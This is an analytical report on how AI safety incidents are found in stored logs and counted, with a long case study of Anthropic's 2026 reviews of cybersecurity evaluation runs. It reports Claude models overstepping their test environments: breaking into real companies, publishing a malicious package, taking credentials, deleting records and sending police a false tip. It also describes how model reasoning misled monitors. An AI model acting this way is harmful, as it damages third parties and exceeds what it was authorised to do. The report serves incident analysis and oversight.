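# Retrospective log review and the counting of AI safety incidents

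## From event to count: why incidents go unnoticed and logs still hold them

Retrospective log review means searching stored records of an AI system's actions for events that nobody noticed, or nobody understood, at the time. The companies and public institutes that test AI models keep very large numbers of these records. In 2026, several of these organisations searched their old records and found safety incidents that had happened weeks or months earlier. In this report, an incident is an event that meets a stated threshold of seriousness and in which an AI system did something its operator did not intend or authorise.

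These searches add to the public count of incidents, which makes the count hard to interpret. It may rise because AI systems misbehaved more often, or only because people searched more thoroughly or became more willing to publish.

### Runs, transcripts and sandboxes

Most of these incidents involve agents. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Developers test agents with evaluations. An evaluation run is one test session in which a model receives a task and software records its actions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this a trial in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Testers run each task several times because a model's behaviour varies between attempts.

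Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe a typical set-up in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. They ran an agent ten times on each of forty tasks from capture-the-flag contests, for a total of 400 runs. In these security exercises, the player must break into a computer system and find a hidden string of text, the "flag". The agent had a command line and a Python interpreter inside a container, an isolated compartment of a computer, and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. A correct flag counted as a pass and anything else as a failure.

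The container in that test was a sandbox, an environment closed off from the outside to keep an agent's actions from affecting real systems. A configuration mistake, such as a network connection left open, can let the agent's attacks reach real machines.

A transcript stores the prompts, the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results from a run. "Log" is a broader term that also covers data such as timestamps and error codes. The written reasoning is especially useful to investigators because it often contains signs of what an agent is about to do before the agent takes any outward action. But it is imperfect evidence, because it does not always match the process that produced the model's actions.

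### The steps before an incident counts

In an invented case, a company tests an agent on a programming task. The disk fills up, and the agent, which has wider access than anyone intended, deletes a colleague's backup on a real server to make room. It then fixes the program, and the run passes.

An incident can go unnoticed because evaluation software runs many tasks at once and usually scores only the end state. Anthropic's guide advises that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designer did not foresee. This is a sound way to measure ability, and the same guide tells testers to read transcripts before they trust a score. But a run that deletes a backup gets the same mark as one that reaches the same end state without deleting it. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*,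 Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe two coding agents that a pass rate treats alike, although one fails through a small syntax error and the other by deleting an entire branch of a code repository.

Next, the deletion has to be in the record. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) want developers to store the inputs and outputs of every component of an agent, since an agent may contain several models and the code connecting them. They also report that such records can be short-lived. At that time, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs from customers' use of its models for thirty days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. A later search can't find incidents in traffic that wasn't stored. A developer's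 own test runs fall outside these customer agreements, which helps explain why old evaluations are a productive place to look for incidents. Even there, a transcript covers only what passed through the agent. The state of the colleague's server afterwards would be recorded only in the server's own logs, if at all.

Someone must then search the record, which can be very long. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers 6,390 transcripts and notes that many of the institute's transcripts run to the equivalent of dozens of pages. At an assumed thirty pages each, that is about 190,000 pages. Human readers tire and cover the material unevenly, so reviewers either read a sample or use scanners, automated methods that range from a plain word search to a second language model working from written criteria. Some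 runs are removed before the search begins. Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs from their own data, which is routine when measuring ability. It is riskier when searching for incidents, since it would also remove a run that broke off because the agent had wrecked its own machine.

A search of transcripts can still miss relevant cases. Dubois and colleagues wanted to find runs in which a model had refused its task, and began with a scanner for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It caught a few cases, but when they read transcripts by hand, they found that models refused in many other words, particularly across different generations of model. They then built a scanner around a language model, which scored 0.998 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. When they reviewed its results, they noticed that some models gave up, claiming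 that the task was unsolvable, and they widened their definition of refusal to include these cases. The F1 score measures how well a scanner matches a definition, but the definition may be too narrow. In the invented case, a scanner built to find cheating might miss the deleted backup, because the agent did not cheat.

If a reviewer does see the deletion, whether it counts as an incident depends on the definition used. The OECD reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights or damage to property. It uses "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. If the colleague had a second copy, one reviewer may log a hazard, another may log an incident, and a third may decide that the matter is too small to record.

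The last step is disclosure. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find, and that the main public databases rely on news reports or voluntary submissions, so an incident that stays inside a company never reaches them. Developers can also have good reasons not to disclose an incident, such as privacy and the security of those affected. Kirgis and colleagues place the more basic problem at an earlier step, because good log analysis takes time and money and few people hold anyone accountable for skipping it.

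### Why a later search can succeed

Whoever sets up a live monitor has to decide in advance what should raise an alarm. Kirgis and colleagues argue that even the most rigorous testers cannot do this completely, because capable agents solve long tasks in unexpected ways. Reviewing logs afterward does not require that foresight. If the software recorded the whole run, a reviewer can find that an agent deleted a backup months later, even if nobody thought to check for that at the time.

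AgentHarm tests whether agents will carry out harmful requests. Dubois and colleagues recount that researchers discovered only after its release that its error messages displayed the test's full file path, which included the word "benchmark" and so gave models a clue that they were being tested. The clue had been in the logs all along. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also searched old evaluation logs collected for other purposes and found that agents had cheated.

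Later readers also know how the run ended, which can change the meaning of an early step. They can compare thousands of runs to find patterns that no single run would reveal, and if their criteria turn out to be wrong, they can correct them and search again with a newer scanner. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes criteria for AI reviewers that included an "other" category, so that the reviewers could flag kinds of cheating the staff had not listed.

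Epidemiologists have long had a comparable tool. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) describes blood surveys that detect antibodies left by past infections, including infections in people who never felt ill. Antibodies fade, so investigators have to know how fast. A log's retention period sets a similar but more abrupt limit, because the records are deleted when it ends.

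### The arithmetic of detection

Two proportions govern how many incidents a search will find. Coverage is the share of the relevant records that the review searches at all. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of true incidents within the searched records that the search finds. Together they give

*expected detected incidents = actual incidents × coverage × sensitivity*

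and a published count needs one more factor, the share of detected incidents that the operator discloses. Records that nobody kept belong under coverage, as relevant records that no one can search. Failures of recognition come under sensitivity.

Suppose twenty incidents occur at a company in each of two years. In the first year, staff search a tenth of the runs with a method that finds half of the incidents in them. In the second year, they search nearly all the runs with a better method.

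| | Incidents that occur | Coverage | Sensitivity | Expected finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 20 | 10% | 50% | 1 |
| Year two | 20 | 90% | 80% | 14.4 |

The count rises about fourteenfold although the systems' behaviour has not changed. Even if the systems had improved and there were only ten incidents in the second year, the better search would find about seven of them, so the count would still rise. Changes in disclosure can widen the gap further. If the company publishes half of its finds in the first year and all of them in the second, the expected public count rises from 0.5 to 14.4, nearly twenty-nine times as many.

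"Expected" means the average over many repetitions, and with low coverage a single year can differ greatly from that average. Each incident in year one has a 5% chance of discovery (10% of 50%). If the chances are independent, the probability that the staff find none of the twenty is 0.95^20, or about 36%, and the company would then end the year with no incidents on record.

The formula also assumes that incidents are spread evenly over searched and unsearched runs, but reviewers rarely choose runs at random. If the tenth they searched in year one was the riskiest tenth and held half of all the incidents, they would expect to find five incidents instead of one. Strictly, the formula should use the share of incidents that lie in the searched records, but nobody knows that share beforehand.

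Public health agencies routinely run the calculation backwards, estimating the true number of infections from the cases reported. They picture surveillance as a pyramid, with all infections at the base and reported cases at the tip, each level capturing only part of the one below. In an example from Gibbons and colleagues, health services report 55% of the infected people who attend, 60% of people with symptoms attend, and 90% of infections cause symptoms. A thousand reported cases then imply about 1,800 people who attended, 3,000 with symptoms and 3,300 infections. *The burden of legionnaires' disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017* gives the rule for each level, which is to multiply by one over the probability of passing to the next level up.

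In year one of the invented example, the multiplier is one over 0.05, or twenty. Finding one incident gives an estimate of twenty, which is correct. But finding two would give forty, and finding none would give zero, however large the multiplier. A large multiplier magnifies the effect of chance on the estimate. In year two the multiplier is only about 1.4, so the estimate is steadier.

The multiplier also requires the scanner's sensitivity, which is the hardest of these quantities to get. Dubois and colleagues recommend that reviewers look for missed incidents in a sample of the records that the scanner did not flag. This works well for common behaviours but may not for rare ones. If ten missed incidents lie among 100,000 unflagged transcripts, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a one in ten chance of containing any of them. Dubois and colleagues suggest running a deliberately broad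 scanner first and reading what it flags, which helps but still leaves out anything the broad scanner misses.

Precision is the share of flagged records that prove to be true incidents. If the second-year search has a precision of 20%, its fourteen or so true incidents will be among about seventy flagged records, and a person has to read them all. Low precision adds work, but it does not distort the count as long as someone checks every flag, as CAISI's staff did for each successful case of cheating that they reported. Kirgis and colleagues accept this extra work for rare and serious events. False alarms are easy to weed out by hand when there are few of them, so the effort should go into missing as few incidents as possible.

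### Rates, units and dates

Turning a count into a rate requires the exposure, which is the number of runs in which the incident could have happened. Suppose the company made 100,000 such runs in the first year and 400,000 in the second. With twenty incidents each year, the rate fell from 20 to 5 per 100,000 runs, even though the number of incidents found rose fourteenfold. The denominator should exclude runs in which the incident was impossible. An agent with no network connection cannot break into an outside server, and including a million harmless runs of this kind would make any rate of break-ins look tiny. It is also wrong to divide the incidents found in a partial search by all the runs that took place, because this assumes that the unsearched runs contained no incidents.

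The unit of count can change the total as much as any of this. If an agent deletes backups in five runs of the same test, on servers that belong to two organisations, a headline could fairly report one incident, five runs or two victims. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which covers the company's July 2026 review of 141,006 evaluation runs, counts three incidents but six runs.

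Finally, every incident has three dates. The occurrence date is when it happened, the discovery date is when its operator learned of it, and the disclosure date is when the public did. A backup might be lost in March, the loss discovered in a review in October, and the newspapers might report it in December. Outsiders see only the disclosure date unless the operator supplies the others. Because a retrospective review searches old logs, it often finds incidents long after they occurred. If the company in the example also applies its better method to the first year's stored logs, it will have about twenty-eight incidents to disclose in year two, compared with one in year one, even though fourteen or fifteen occurred in each year.

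## Anthropic's July 2026 review of 141,006 evaluation runs

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic runs similar tests on its Claude models, so it searched its own records for anything comparable. Within two days of starting, it found three break-ins that nobody at the company had known about.

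### Nine days in July

According to the timeline Anthropic published with its findings, the search began on 23 July and soon turned up transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. The company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and by 24 July it had identified all three incidents. On 27 July it notified Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests, and tried to alert the three organisations whose systems Claude had entered. It had reached only two of them when it published its account on 30 July.

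The earliest incidents date from April, so they were in the records for roughly twelve to sixteen weeks before anyone found them. Disclosure followed six days later.

For the July review, Anthropic searched only the 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access. It does not state what period they cover. Anthropic began testing its models' hacking skills in February 2025, with forty capture-the-flag challenges from a benchmark called Cybench, and has added many more tests since.

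In September, Anthropic said it had used an "agentic search" because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. In such a search, an AI model decides which queries to run and which records to open. This is fast, but a run counted as "reviewed" may not have been read in full by any person or model. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August.

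### The three incidents

All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises against fictional targets. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open.

The first incident involved Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, posted in mid-August, describes the exercise as a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company database. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name and failed to notice that it matched a real web domain. In four runs, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke into its systems. It took login credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found. Anthropic reported in September, but not in July, that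 the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 found a document telling an invented firm's new employees to install a software package that did not exist. The model wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and fifteen real systems installed and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude obtained credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems, though it had not set out to attack the company. Anthropic later said it believed all fifteen systems belonged to security vendors doing similar checks.

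In the third incident, an internal research model that could not reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 hosts on the internet and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it concluded that the system was real and unrelated to the exercise, and it stopped.

### Why nobody had noticed

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the connection was open. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, and says a careful check of every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped expose it. Some of Irregular's tests need internet access because real attackers use it. The firm has since promised a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with its customers.

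Live monitoring might have caught the mistake, but the models practised attacks without the monitoring and misuse filters that Anthropic applies to its public products. Testers leave these off on purpose because they can't measure what a model is able to do if filters keep blocking it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had moved about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy in the spring, and had built monitoring for its internal coding agents. The company concedes that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

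Anthropic does not give the size of its sample. If it had drawn 1% of the runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six runs in which Claude broke into a real system would have been about 6%. With a 10% sample, it would have been about 47%. Even if the sample had included such a run, the automated reviewer would still have had to detect the break-in.

Real intrusions are unusually hard to recognize in this kind of test because the tester has asked the model to attack. Irregular says that existing monitors flag most of a model's legitimate moves in such an exercise as suspicious, and that the real intrusions usually came late, often hundreds of turns into a run. According to Anthropic, each of the runs involved took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Justin Elze of the security consultancy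 TrustedSec says that Irregular should have solved the problem before selling its testing services.

The Mythos 5 run gives Elze's complaint some support. The model reached the real internet at around the 30th of its 1,881 actions and published the harmful package after about 1,400. A monitor that looked for outside connections, without judging whether an attack was legitimate, could have raised an alarm long before the model published the package.

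The models' written reasoning also contained warnings. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the reasoning eventually identified the target as real. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but its later reasoning again treated its surroundings as simulated. A person who read that passage would probably have looked into it. When Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, they caught the other incidents but missed this one, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

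No complaint came from outside either. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the activity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, says that none of the three had, and one passage of Anthropic's own account can be read that way. But Anthropic was still trying to contact the third organisation when it published its account, so two is the safer number. PyPI's security systems did remove the package automatically, but this did not reveal that an AI company's test had produced it, and the PyPI team learned of the incident from Anthropic.

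### What the July search did differently

The evidence found in July had been in the April transcripts all along, but OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic something specific to look for, signs that Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. Searching for these signs is much more useful than searching for attacks, which appear in almost every capture-the-flag transcript. A sealed environment should produce no outside connections, so most matches deserve a closer look. That probably explains why Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on the first day of searching 141,006 runs.

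Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido, told Nolan that it was encouraging to see Anthropic review its old runs and publish quickly, but concerning that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring. Both points are fair, since a July review could reveal the intrusions but came too late to prevent one that happened in April.

A count also misses misconduct when the search is built around one sign or the threshold of seriousness is high. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes several kinds of lesser misbehaviour. In one, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In another, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some cases involved American government websites. Anthropic considers all of this significantly less severe than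 the break-ins and says the known cases had minimal real-world impact. Someone with a lower threshold could still reasonably count an unauthorised command on another organisation's server as an incident, and would then get a higher total for the same company and year.

### Three incidents, six runs and how many organisations?

The July review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 2.1 per 100,000 (one in 47,000). Four of the six affected runs were of the same test and led to the same company, so counting runs instead of incidents doubles the rate to about 4.3 per 100,000 (one in 23,500). The rate by runs is the better guide to how often a test ended in a break-in, while the incident count is the number of separate intrusions Anthropic had to investigate.

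Most headlines used the number of organisations, including PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). Three is the correct number of organisations whose systems Claude entered and explored, but it excludes the other fourteen systems that ran the malicious package. If the fifteen systems belonged to fifteen different vendors, as Anthropic's later account implies, Claude either broke into or ran its code at seventeen organisations. None of these totals include the 9,000 hosts that the research model scanned.

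Irregular argues for a smaller count, saying that its customers' disclosures all go back to one evaluation scenario and are "not materially separate incidents". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected to the reasoning itself, telling The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He is right, because even if closing the open connection is a single fix, three organisations each had an intruder in their systems and have their own damage to assess.

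Anthropic rightly tried to restrict the denominator to runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, but it does not say in how many of the 141,006 runs the connection was actually open. If the number were, hypothetically, 20,000, the six affected runs would give a rate of 30 per 100,000, about seven times the 4.3 per 100,000 calculated from the published data. The lower figure is the rate among the runs Anthropic chose to search, and it does not measure how likely Claude is to attack a real system when it has internet access.

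Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its "advanced simulations", or fewer than 10 per 100,000. This rate is compatible with Anthropic's, but neither independently confirms the other. Irregular's rate covers several customers' models and a narrower class of tests, and the firm does not publish the number of incidents or simulations behind it. If Irregular counts each affected run as an incident, Anthropic's six alone would require more than 60,000 such simulations for the rate to be correct.

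A count of only three is also subject to chance. If incidents occur independently, the usual 95% range around that count is about 0.6 to 8.8, or 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000 runs. Treating the six runs as separate observations would make the range misleadingly narrow, because the four Opus 4.7 runs shared a task, a model and an unlucky choice of name. The range accounts only for chance, not for incidents that the search missed, and in July Anthropic gave no estimate of the search's sensitivity.

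### Anthropic's first reading of the cause

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure (a fault in how people set up and ran the test) than to an alignment failure (a fault in the model's own conduct, such as a willingness to do harm that its developers did not want). Anthropic said it had told Claude to attack a target and had wrongly told it that the internet was out of reach, so it was arguably reasonable for Claude to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The models used basic techniques and stuck to the assigned task, and Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

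Irregular likewise told Semafor that this was not a "sandbox escape" (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). The distinction is real, because OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out, while Claude used a connection that people had left open.

But some evidence in the same account suggests the models were also at fault. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising in its reasoning that a system was real, and in two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic said that how far Mythos 5 went to publish its package fell short of ideal behaviour. Anthropic also stresses that the prompt in the first test set no limits on where to look for the flag, but Irregular says the instructions also listed the internal addresses where the model should find its target. If so, the model had less reason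 to turn to the public internet. In September, Anthropic revised its interpretation and put more of the blame on the models' conduct.

The three models also behaved differently once there were signs that the target was real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, continued, Mythos 5 raised the possibility but dismissed it, and the research model, the newest, stopped. Anthropic said this pattern is consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but warned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison and that it would need more tests to be confident.

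The warning should carry more weight than the pattern. Each model faced a different task and different clues, and two of the three models appear in only one run each. The review also selected runs by their outcome. If Opus 4.7 had noticed the open internet in another run and stopped before breaking into anything, that run would not be among the incidents, so these six runs cannot show how often any of the models behaves well. Irregular doubts that its name-matching test reveals much about any particular model, because the real company lacked common protections and most leading models could easily have broken into it.

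Nearly everything known about the July review comes from Anthropic, which carried it out. The company chose which records to search, decided what was serious enough to report and wrote the descriptions, and it has not named the victims. It also had an interest in the result. Nolan notes that it was preparing for a stock market listing, and a misconfigured test is less alarming to investors than a reckless model. But it voluntarily disclosed three intrusions that no outsider had reported, which a company concerned only with its image would have had little reason to do. Irregular gives the same main facts about the first incident, but it worked with Anthropic on the review and has its own reputation to protect.

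Anthropic has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can check that incident more directly. For the others, it has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and gives METR access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts, including some from outside the period when the incidents occurred.

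## The incident the first search missed, and the search of 481 million transcripts

In August 2026, while Anthropic's staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR, they found a set that the July review had not searched. The tests in that set also had an unintended internet connection. The staff scanned the transcripts and found a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It had happened in January, about three months before the earliest incident the company announced in July. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, after a much larger search for similar incidents.

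### The January run

The model was a checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training. Its task was a capture-the-flag exercise. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* notes that Irregular had built this one too. The model accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It recognised that it could no longer complete the task and entered a command to end the run. The command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its testing software, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

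It also looked for other ways to reach the target and found the route to the internet that the internal research model would use months later. On an outside party's machine, it found a password in a file and used it to gain administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to enter, and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token allowance.

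Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three, mainly because the model kept trying to stop. That counts in the model's favour, though it matters little to the owner of the system. The failed attempts also left an obvious trail, so a text search for the quit command followed by an error would probably have found this run, even if the person searching did not know that the internet connection was open.

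### Where the July search stopped

The July search missed the incident because nobody had run a scanner on the transcript, and a better scanner would not have changed that.

Anthropic does not say how many transcripts its agentic search missed or why it missed them. Part of the reason may be that the company limited the search to runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. The incidents had happened because Anthropic was mistaken about which tests had internet access, so a search based on that belief was likely to leave out the tests the company was wrong about.

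By late July, Anthropic had the transcript of the research model's run and could see how that model had reached the internet. Listing every test that shared this route would have taken little work. The list should have included the January exercise, which ran in the same vendor's environment and whose model got out the same way.

Three of the four known incidents, or 75%, were in the records that Anthropic searched in July. Nobody could have calculated that share at the time, and it will change if anyone discovers a fifth incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that legal duties to report an incident begin when a company knows of it. In this case, about seven months passed before any such duty could begin.

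### A wider search in two stages

After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,400 times as many as in July. The search covered all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. It also covered transcripts from reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained by attempting tasks and receiving rewards for success, and logs from subagents, which an agent starts to do part of a job.

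The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet). It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, 1.9% of the total. In the second stage, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken a person about 77 working years at one minute each. This review found the four known incidents again and, according to Anthropic, no other case "of similar or worse severity".

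The first stage was deliberately crude. The four incidents comprise seven runs, so even if this stage flagged all seven, fewer than one in a million of its flags led to a known incident. That precision would be far too low if people had to review every flag, but it is acceptable for a filter that uses little compute to discard 98% of the material before a more careful review.

Anthropic already knew of all four incidents when the search of 481 million transcripts began, although The Next Web reported that finding them had required that search. The search added no incidents to the count. Its value is as evidence that there were no more to find, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find an incident if one was there.

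By comparison, METR (2026) announced on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found "no evidence of any agents hacking third parties". It promised more detail later but did not say how many runs it had scanned or how, so readers can conclude little from the null result. Anthropic published the size of each stage of its search and the sign it looked for, so outsiders can work out some of its limits.

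### What four out of four can show

The only direct evidence of the search's sensitivity is that it found all four known incidents, which is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the search finds each incident with probability *s*, independently of the others, it finds all four with probability *s*⁴. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would therefore still find all four about 5% of the time. By the usual convention, this makes 47% the one-sided 95% lower bound on sensitivity, so the result rules out only lower values.

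A search at that lower bound would miss about half of any other incidents in the records. The true sensitivity may well be far higher, but four cases are too few to show it. If the search recovered all seven runs, counting runs instead of incidents would raise the bound to 65%. But Anthropic says only that the search recovered the incidents. Four of the runs also came from one test and led to the same company, so they are hardly seven separate trials.

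Even the 47% figure is valid only if the four incidents are a fair sample of all incidents, which is doubtful. Anthropic's staff knew about these four when they designed the search, and may have chosen the signs to look for, or the instructions to Claude, with them in mind. A search designed that way would find those incidents more easily than others. The known incidents were also conspicuous. The transcripts that Anthropic describes in detail each contain well over a thousand actions, many of them on the public internet. An agent that sent two harmful requests to a stranger's server during a short run would leave much less for a reviewer to notice.

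Reviewers who look for common behaviour, such as cheating on benchmarks, can test a scanner on many real examples. For rare incidents, they would have to create examples. Staff who had not designed the search could edit ordinary transcripts to contain various kinds of break-in, mix them in with the rest and see how many the search recovered. If it found all of sixty planted cases, the lower bound would rise from 47% to 95%. That result would apply only to the kinds of break-in that someone had thought to plant, but it would be much stronger evidence than four cases that were already known.

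### The 472 million transcripts that Claude did not read

The first stage set aside about 472 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed none of them. Dubois and colleagues recommend checking excluded transcripts by reading a random sample. Anthropic doesn't report doing this, though a random sample would be of limited use here.

Suppose that a share *p* of the unflagged transcripts contain a missed incident. The chance that a random sample of *n* of them contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *n* × *p* reaches 3. So if reviewers read *n* random unflagged transcripts and find no incidents, they can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

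| Random transcripts read, with no incidents found | Upper bound on the rate | Missed cases still possible among 472 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | about 142,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | about 1,400 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | about 140 |
| 141 million | 3 in 141 million | about 10 |

By the rule of three, reviewers would need to check a sample of about 141 million transcripts and find no cases to show that the first stage had missed no more than ten. This estimate is a little high, because the rule assumes that the sample is a tiny part of the whole. An exact calculation gives about 112 million, which is still twelve times as many transcripts as Claude reviewed in the second stage.

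Still, there is good reason to expect few missed break-ins among the unflagged transcripts. An agent that breaks into a system over the internet has to connect to it, which nearly always leaves a web address or a public IP address in the log. But this argument rests on how the filter works, and it is weakest in unusual cases. For example, an agent might reach the outside through an internal machine that forwards its traffic, or the software might have cut the relevant output short.

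The 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed deserve at least as much suspicion. All of them showed some sign of internet access, and finding an incident among them depended on a model's judgement. A model's stated reasoning can mislead an automated reviewer. To put an upper limit of ten on the missed incidents, people would need to read about 2.8 million of the transcripts that Claude had dismissed and find none. It would be more practical to sample most heavily where incidents are most likely, such as in long hacking exercises that were supposed to be offline.

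### Incidents outside the search

The null result also covers only one kind of incident. The invented agent that deletes a colleague's backup on a company server would not contact a public address, so the first stage would exclude its transcript. The search covered "many" of the evaluations unrelated to hacking, which implies it left some out. Anthropic deals separately with an incident that UK AISI reported from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5, so four is not the total for Claude models everywhere.

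Within weeks, Anthropic had found more cases of misconduct below its severity threshold, some involving government websites. It published these cases on 9 October. According to a White House statement quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the company discovered them in late September.

In one incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* dates the tip to 18 July and its discovery to 28 September. The police department had treated the message as spam, but called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

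It is unclear whether that transcript was among the 481 million. If it was, the first stage would have done little to pick it out. An outside connection is alarming in a test that should be offline, but this test deliberately used live websites, so every run would have contained web addresses. A reviewer would have had to notice that the model should not have submitted this particular form. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, a Japanese account of the October disclosure, describes how Anthropic's review began with hacking tests meant to be offline and later moved on to tests on live websites, so extending the search also changed what the company was looking for.

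Some evidence lies outside Anthropic's records. While Opus 4.7 was inside the real company's system, it found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left. They could have come from the other runs of the same test or from another developer's model. The company's server logs might show where the accounts came from, and might also reveal intrusions that no search of Anthropic's transcripts could find.

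### One in 69 million, or four in five

Dividing seven affected runs by 481 million transcripts gives a rate of about one in 69 million. The July figures, six runs in 141,006, gave one in 23,500. The apparent rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000 in six weeks, even though Anthropic had found another break-in.

The larger denominator consists mostly of transcripts that had little chance of containing an incident. It includes enormous numbers of training and test transcripts in which Claude had no internet connection or no reason to attack anything. It also doesn't count runs consistently, because a run that uses several subagents can produce several transcripts.

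July's denominator of 141,006 is more appropriate, but it leaves out the set that contained the January run, so dividing seven by it would be wrong. A correct rate would also include the missed transcripts in the denominator, and Anthropic has not said how many there were. If there were fewer than about 23,500, affected runs were more common in the missed set than in the records searched in July, although a single case is weak evidence of any rate.

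A useful rate would count only runs in which the internet was open and the model had instructions to attack something. It might be better to count only those in which the model was also stuck, since in three of the four incidents the model had lost its target or failed to get the flag from it. The January model had cut off its own target, the research model's target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and Opus 4.7 had spent about 1,800 actions on the right target without success. Nobody has published the number of such runs.

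Anthropic created these conditions in simulated capture-the-flag tasks whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, and ran each of several models 150 times. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of its runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of their runs, respectively.

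Anthropic warns against taking these percentages at face value. The automated tester actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, and a model that decided it was in a simulation was correct this time. But the tests indicate how often a model misbehaves once everything else has gone wrong, which the log searches cannot do. Neither the log search's figure of one in 69 million nor the tests' figure of four in five is the risk that Claude will attack a real system the next time someone leaves a connection open.

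### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic said that Claude had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It based this explanation on the models' written reasoning, which regularly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic withdrew the explanation in September and now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

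The account of what the models did has changed less. Anthropic corrected two details on 10 September: the malicious package had been online for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the research model had entered one neighbouring system, not several. Such mistakes are easy to fix because someone can check the records, but rereading the records will not show whether Mythos 5 meant what it wrote about being in a simulation.

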